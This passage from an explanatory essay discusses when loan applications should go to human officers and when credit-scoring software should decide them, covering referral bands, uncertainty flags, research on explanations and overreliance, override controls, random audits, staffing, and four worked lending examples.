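In the example, the right-hand side is 9.6 percentage points, so a reviewer is not worth paying at any score if their rejection rates for the two groups differ by less than that.

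The bank has to measure d and f among applicants with the same score, because a reviewer who refuses everyone the model rates as risky will reject many more defaulters than good payers overall but add no information beyond the score. The rates will also vary with the type of business. An officer who knows the town's restaurants may justify a wide band for restaurants and none for drone makers, so a single band for the whole bank is a compromise.

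Even a well-chosen band of scores for human review misses errors the model makes with high confidence, such as approving a baker who is about to lose her lease. To catch these, the bank needs other triggers for review, such as a sharp fall in sales, or random checks on the applications that software decides.

### Size limits and reviews of refusals

Many lenders have a person decide every loan above a certain amount, which is sensible given the condition for a band. If the loan is a tenth as large and the gain and loss shrink in proportion, the reviewer's two rejection rates must differ by 96 percentage points to cover the $400, so he would have to be almost perfect. If the loan is ten times as large, a difference of one point is enough.

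Loan size is a poor guide to how hard a loan is to judge. If staff decide only loans above a $100,000 limit, they review a $300,000 application from a dental practice with twenty years of audited accounts, while software decides a $40,000 loan to a shop that opened last month. Borrowers and officers can also get round the limit. Someone who needs $120,000 can apply for two loans of $60,000, and an officer whose bonus depends on quick approvals may suggest it. Lenders can make this harder by counting everything the customer owes towards the limit, as Farm Credit lenders do.

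If people review only refusals, they miss roughly half of the band in the example. The better reviewer is useful at risks from 8.8% to 25.7%, but refusals begin at 16.7%, so he never sees the riskier approvals. His reviews can only add loans, so the lender's average risk rises even if he judges well.

Letting the reviewer decide freely on the riskiest refused applicants would also be expensive. If he decides on applicants with a 50% risk of default, the bank loses an average of $3,400 on each, because the defaulters he approves cost far more than the good payers bring in. A bank that offers every refused applicant a review should therefore require strong new evidence before the reviewer approves a loan at scores this poor.

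### When the model is uncertain

A lender can also refer applications according to the model's doubt about its own prediction. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of doing this under UK law. Under "selective abstention", the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the officer decides without it. Under "selective friction", the officer always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag warns him when it is uncertain. Their measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

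H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the outcome and reaches its maximum of 1 when the predicted risk of default is 50%. This suits the hypothetical lender, which refuses anyone more likely to default than to repay. It works badly for the bank in the example, which would clearly refuse an applicant with a 50% risk. To flag applicants with an 8.8% risk, the bank would have to set the entropy threshold at about 0.43, and it would then flag everyone between 8.8% and 91%. A bank with a low cut-off should instead measure how close an applicant is to that cut-off.

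Entropy also combines doubt about the outcome with doubt about the estimate. A 12% estimate has the same entropy whether it is based on 5,000 similar borrowers or 50, but a lender has more to gain from investigating further in the second case, if it has someone who knows where to look.

Sargeant and colleagues worry most about who gets referred. Groups that lenders have served badly in the past tend to have thinner or messier credit records, so models' predictions about them are more often uncertain. Under abstention, applicants from these groups would wait longer than others with similar finances and depend more on the habits of individual officers. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 unless the lender can justify it, and that abstention also discards a prediction that might still be useful. They consider friction easier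 to defend because everyone goes through the same process.

A yellow flag can still harm applicants. If the model narrowly favours approval but the officer refuses the loan because the flag makes him nervous or because he is prejudiced, the applicant would have been better off with no human involvement. Sargeant and colleagues call this the most troubling outcome. In the most hopeful case, the model leans towards refusal because its data include few people like the applicant, and the officer approves her because he knows more. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this happens often. The study they cite, by Angelova and co-authors, examined bail judges rather than lenders, but staff at the African bank also showed little skill when they overrode its system's refusals.

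Their argument is a legal one and rests on a hypothetical lender, and they accept that nobody yet knows whether friction improves credit decisions. If friction proves harmful, a lender could have the officer record an opinion before seeing the prediction. This would keep the applicant in the same process as everyone else and give the lender a second opinion that the model has not influenced.

Software can also learn from past results when to refer an application. In "learning to defer", a second model, often called a router, assigns each case to the person or the algorithm, whichever is likely to do better. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) argues that this is most promising where neither is better on every kind of case. Applied to the referral band, the router would estimate the reviewer's skill separately for each kind of application. If it estimated that reviewers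 do better than the credit model on seasonal businesses but not on dental practices, it would refer the seasonal businesses even when the credit model's confidence was high.

A router needs good records of officers' past performance, but lending records can be misleading. If officers approved some weak-looking firms because of facts they never wrote down, the router may treat all such firms as safe. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) develops a method that allows for unrecorded factors like these and tests it on examples that include financial lending. One version also chooses which expert should receive a case. That would suit a bank with a restaurant specialist, though the router's estimate of her skill would become useless if she left.

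An algorithm designed to be accurate on its own may not be the best one to advise a person. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) tested this in a hiring experiment. People advised by the algorithm that performed best alone did no better than people or algorithms working separately. People whose advice was designed around what people do well did better than either people or algorithms alone. Of two such designs, the simpler one worked better in practice than the one that was best in theory. Hiring decisions in a twelve-minute experiment differ greatly from loan decisions, but a lender could run the same comparison with its own officers.

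### Deciding after a recommendation

Loan officers who see every application and the model's advice can catch mistakes at any level of predicted risk, as long as they keep looking for them. The most encouraging evidence that reviewers do this comes from microlending. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) describes a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian lender that varied how much evaluators knew about each applicant and whether they saw an explanation of the model's recommendation.

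According to W. P. Carey News' *Better together* (2025), some evaluators saw 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income and home ownership. Others saw about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use, spending on games, and visits to places such as cinemas and hospitals. The default rate was nearly 12.8% before the lender introduced AI. With the larger set of facts, it was 10.6% when people decided alone, 5.2% when the model decided alone, and 3.1% when people decided with the model's recommendation and an explanation of it.

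Evaluators improved on the model only when they had both the extra facts and the explanation of the model's reasoning. Lu and Zhang believe this combination made evaluators stop and think, and connect the facts highlighted in the explanation to others the model had left out. For example, the model used online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men, and evaluators who saw the explanation tended to reduce the resulting gender gap.

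Cutting the default rate from 5.2% to 3.1% is a large relative improvement, but it may not cover its cost on a small loan. If a default loses the lender $500, the reduction of 2.1 percentage points saves $10.50 per loan, which pays for little of an evaluator's time. Many lenders also could not or would not collect data on where applicants spend their afternoons.

A default rate can also fall because evaluators reject more applicants, including good ones. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) uses a field experiment with the same four combinations of information and explanation. Lu says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains did not come from changing approval standards. People and the algorithm together rejected fewer good applicants, without a significant increase in approvals that went bad.

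The gains from overriding the algorithm came from a small number of cases, and frequent disagreement with it made decisions worse. Evaluators were best at judging when to override the algorithm if its reasons contradicted its recommendation. For example, it might recommend refusing a borrower and list her falling debts and regular savings as the main reasons. Thinking differently from the algorithm led evaluators to disagree with it more often, but did not by itself improve the results. Showing them its reasoning hardly changed how often they disagreed, but made their overrides more accurate.

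Explanations had worse effects in another study. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge loan applicants from 11 facts about each. Participants answered on their own, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Some could explore the advice through a dashboard of explanations and others through a chat assistant. Both groups relied on the AI too much, including when it was wrong, and a chat assistant that used a large language model made this worse. The researchers suspect that the explanations gave people a false sense that they understood the system.

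*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a similar online experiment with 288 people and eight loan requests. Participants followed the AI more, and with less mental effort, when it reported high confidence. They were more accurate when told what would have to change for the AI to reverse its prediction, especially when the AI was right, although they found these explanations harder to understand. Listing the facts that drove a prediction did not improve accuracy. The effect of confidence is a concern for any lender that flags uncertain cases, because officers may think less carefully about cases without a flag.

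These experiments are better evidence of how people respond to a screen than of how bankers lend. He and colleagues chose loan approval partly because ordinary people are familiar with it, and their participants could not telephone the applicant and knew only the 11 facts. The microloan evaluators did this work for a living and had far more information, which may be why explanations helped them.

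Professional experience does not fully protect against biased advice, though. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave hiring and lending decisions to 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in only 55% of cases, but they were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The European Commission's account of the research (EU Policy Lab, 2025) adds that using the fair AI reduced gender bias without removing it. The choice of model therefore still matters when a person reviews its advice.

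Reviewers can also make the mistake of averaging their own estimate with the model's. Research by Balakrishnan and co-authors, summarised in *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (Hu, Rombouts and Wilms, 2025), found that people tend to do this. Suppose the model estimates a firm's risk at 10%, and the officer, who has read the same file, guesses 20%. Averaging gives 15%, although he has no information that the model lacks. But if he has just learned that the firm's main customer is closing, 15% may be much too low. The research also found that showing people which facts the algorithm had used helped them make better adjustments.

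People may also improve on a model's decisions by interpreting the same facts differently. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, studied loans from 2007 to 2020 at LendingClub, which set interest rates by algorithm and picked some borrowers at random for human verification. Verified borrowers paid higher rates than unverified ones with identical recorded profiles, and the increases helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's rate. The researchers estimate that this mainly reflects better screening rather than higher rates causing defaults, though they think reviewers may also have raised rates out of caution. LendingClub did not pick all verified borrowers at random, so the result depends on how well the researchers matched them with unverified ones. Checking documents could also have given reviewers facts that the algorithm lacked, in which case they were not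 just interpreting the same facts differently.

Reviewers may become less useful as models improve. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which people put in less effort when the AI is more accurate, so a better AI can make the person and the AI perform worse together. An officer who finds three mistakes in 100 recommendations spends most of his time confirming what the model recommended. A lender could help him stay alert by adding test files with known errors and telling him afterwards how many he caught.

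### Entering an officer's judgement into the model

A lender can treat the officer's opinion as one more piece of evidence instead of giving him the final decision. The better reviewer in the referral example rejects 60% of future defaulters and 20% of good payers. His "reject" is three times as common among defaulters as among good payers, so it should triple the odds of default, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of default. His "approve" is half as common among defaulters (40% against 80%), so it should halve the odds.

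An applicant with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. If the officer would reject her, her estimated risk rises to 25% and the bank refuses. If he would approve her, it falls to about 5% and the bank lends. An applicant with a 50% risk still has a 33% risk after the officer's approval, so the bank refuses her anyway and avoids the expensive mistakes he would make if he decided alone. The weaker reviewer's record gives his verdicts less weight, so they would move the 10% applicant only to about 13% or 9%, below the cut-off either way.

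The slider that Costello and colleagues tested gave suppliers' judgement full weight, regardless of how often they had been right. Some suppliers may also have used the slider to win sales. A lender that wants an officer's opinion as an input should therefore ask how likely the borrower is to repay, rather than whether to lend, because the officer's sales target could influence the answer to the second question.

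Officers learn how to get the result they want from this design, as they seem to have done with the European bank's questionnaire. The lender can remove the easiest way to do this by having officers submit an answer before they see the score and not letting them change it. The lender also needs enough past verdicts from each officer to estimate how far to trust that officer. A new officer has none, so the system would have to give them an average weight at first.

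### Controls on overrides

Written reasons are the most common control. A reason is most useful when it names a fact others can check, such as a cancelled lease, and when the officer must write it before learning whether his manager agrees. Sargeant and colleagues would also require reasons when an officer agrees with an uncertain prediction. If only overrides need an explanation, a busy officer can save ten minutes by agreeing. They think this requirement is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but say researchers still need to find out which forms of documentation improve decisions.

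Limiting the number of overrides is a blunter way to divide decisions. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told bank managers to review reports on how overrides performed, and listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had seen. Some American bankers believe that examiners look for discrimination once overrides pass 10% of decisions. BankersOnline, a trade website, describes this as hearsay and says the examination procedures contain no such figure.

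A fixed limit on overrides can also do harm. If the model is wrong about 12% of a town's firms after a factory closes, an officer with a 10% limit will run out of overrides before correcting every mistake. It would be better for the bank to review the overrides and the model when an officer reaches the limit. The bank should count approvals and refusals by override separately, because a combined rate can hide an officer who approves his friends' loans and refuses strangers'.

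Random audits cover decisions that no trigger would flag, including those that software made alone. Suppose a bank re-examines 200 of the 10,000 applications its software settled last quarter. If a fault affects one application in 50, the chance that the sample includes no affected application is less than 2%. If the fault affects one in 1,000, that chance is about 82%, so a clean audit doesn't prove that the software is sound. The auditor should decide each case before seeing the original result.

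It is hard to track an officer's results because the lender can see which of his approved loans default, but not which of the applicants he refused would have repaid. An officer whose bank counts only defaults will learn to refuse more applicants. Lu recommends that lenders review how overrides affect both bad approvals and wrong refusals, which means making some loans that the officer or the model would have refused.

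In the referral example, if the model is right that an applicant has a 20% risk of default, lending to that applicant costs the bank an expected $1,000. Approving 100 such applicants at random would cost about $100,000, and the standard error of the measured default rate would be about 4 percentage points. If the true rate were near 10%, the bank would instead earn about $200,000 and learn that it had been wrongly turning these borrowers away. Smaller loans would make the test cheaper, though borrowers may find them easier to repay. The bank has to choose the applicants at random, or officers will fill the sample with applicants they like.

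Human review takes staff, and a bank needs the most staff when conditions change. Suppose 15% of 10,000 monthly applications fall in the band sent for human review, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews take 750 hours, which requires five full-time officers working 150 hours a month. If a recession raises applications to 15,000 and pushes 30% of them into the band, the bank needs 15 officers. With only five, each file would get ten minutes, and officers could end up rubber-stamping decisions just as the model became less reliable. In 2020, American car lenders moved few loan decisions from software to people.

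A bank can plan ahead by training staff from other departments or deciding which reviews to drop. In the band calculation, a review by the better reviewer adds $800 to an application with a 20% risk, $520 at 12% and only $40 at 9%, so the bank should drop the 9% cases first. It must also update the probabilities, because a model that underestimates everyone's risk will put the wrong applicants at the front of the queue.

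### Four applications

**A small term loan to an established firm.** A plumbing company with twelve years of accounts asks for $50,000 on the same terms as in the referral example. If the model estimates its risk at 5%, software should approve the loan unless the file contains something unusual. At 12%, a review by an officer with the better reviewer's skill adds $520, and an officer who already knows the owner could do it faster. If the only person available doesn't know the owner and has the weaker reviewer's skill, following the model is better for the bank.

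The bank should also refer the firm to an officer if a striking figure appears, such as sales that have halved, even when the overall score is good. Liu found that officers used such figures to decide where to look for more information, and that the information helped. The officer should find out why sales fell and record the answer. The model can then reweigh the application, because officers in Liu's study tended to overreact to the figure itself.

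Suppose a former restaurant manager applies for a $50,000 loan to open her own restaurant. The model has few comparable cases, and loan officers chose most of them, so its estimate deserves little trust even if it falls well inside the approval range. Referring the application to a person makes sense if the bank has someone who knows restaurants. That person can ask what rent she has agreed with the landlord, compare her sales forecast with the number of tables, and call her last employer. If nobody at the bank can do this, a referral only replaces the model's guess with a person's.

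When a new firm applies, the bank should have the loan officer record an estimate before seeing the model's, because new firms are where the bank has the most to learn about the accuracy of both. It could also approve a random sample of the new firms it would normally refuse, using smaller loans or a government guarantee to limit its losses. After a few years, it would know whether its officers had been choosing good businesses or had only been swayed by confident owners.

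A corn grower wants to renew the operating loan that pays for his seed and fuel. Software can renew it if he repaid last year's loan from the harvest, his total debt is below the lender's limit, and his yields were similar to his neighbours'. Otherwise a loan officer should decide, and should visit the farm first if the way it is run has changed or the data don't explain a bad year.

Timing makes this harder for farm loans than for the business loans. Suppose a lender has 400 renewals to complete in the eight weeks before planting, and a review with a farm visit takes three hours. In an ordinary year, it refers 60 of them to an officer, which takes 180 of the 320 hours that one full-time officer has. After a drought, it may need to refer 250, which would take 750 hours. The lender knows by autumn that the harvest was poor, so it can start the visits then. It can also use crop images to find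 the farms that did worse than their neighbours, and visit those first.

The care worker with no credit history applies for a card with a $1,000 limit. Suppose the bank earns $60 on a good customer in the first year, loses $700 on a default, and spends $30 on a review. To cover the cost of the review, the reviewer's rejection rate would have to be 54 percentage points higher for applicants who would default than for those who would repay. The better reviewer in the earlier example manages a difference of 40 points, and he had business accounts to read. Software should decide from her bank-account data, perhaps starting her with a $300 limit and raising it as she repays.

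If software refuses an applicant, a person should still be available to hear her case, as EU consumer credit rules require. The reviewer should check whether the data are wrong or incomplete, correct the record if so, and have the software assess her again. The bank could also accept a few randomly chosen refused applicants at the $300 limit to find out whether the model is turning away people who would have repaid. This test would be cheap because each default would lose the bank at most $300 of principal.
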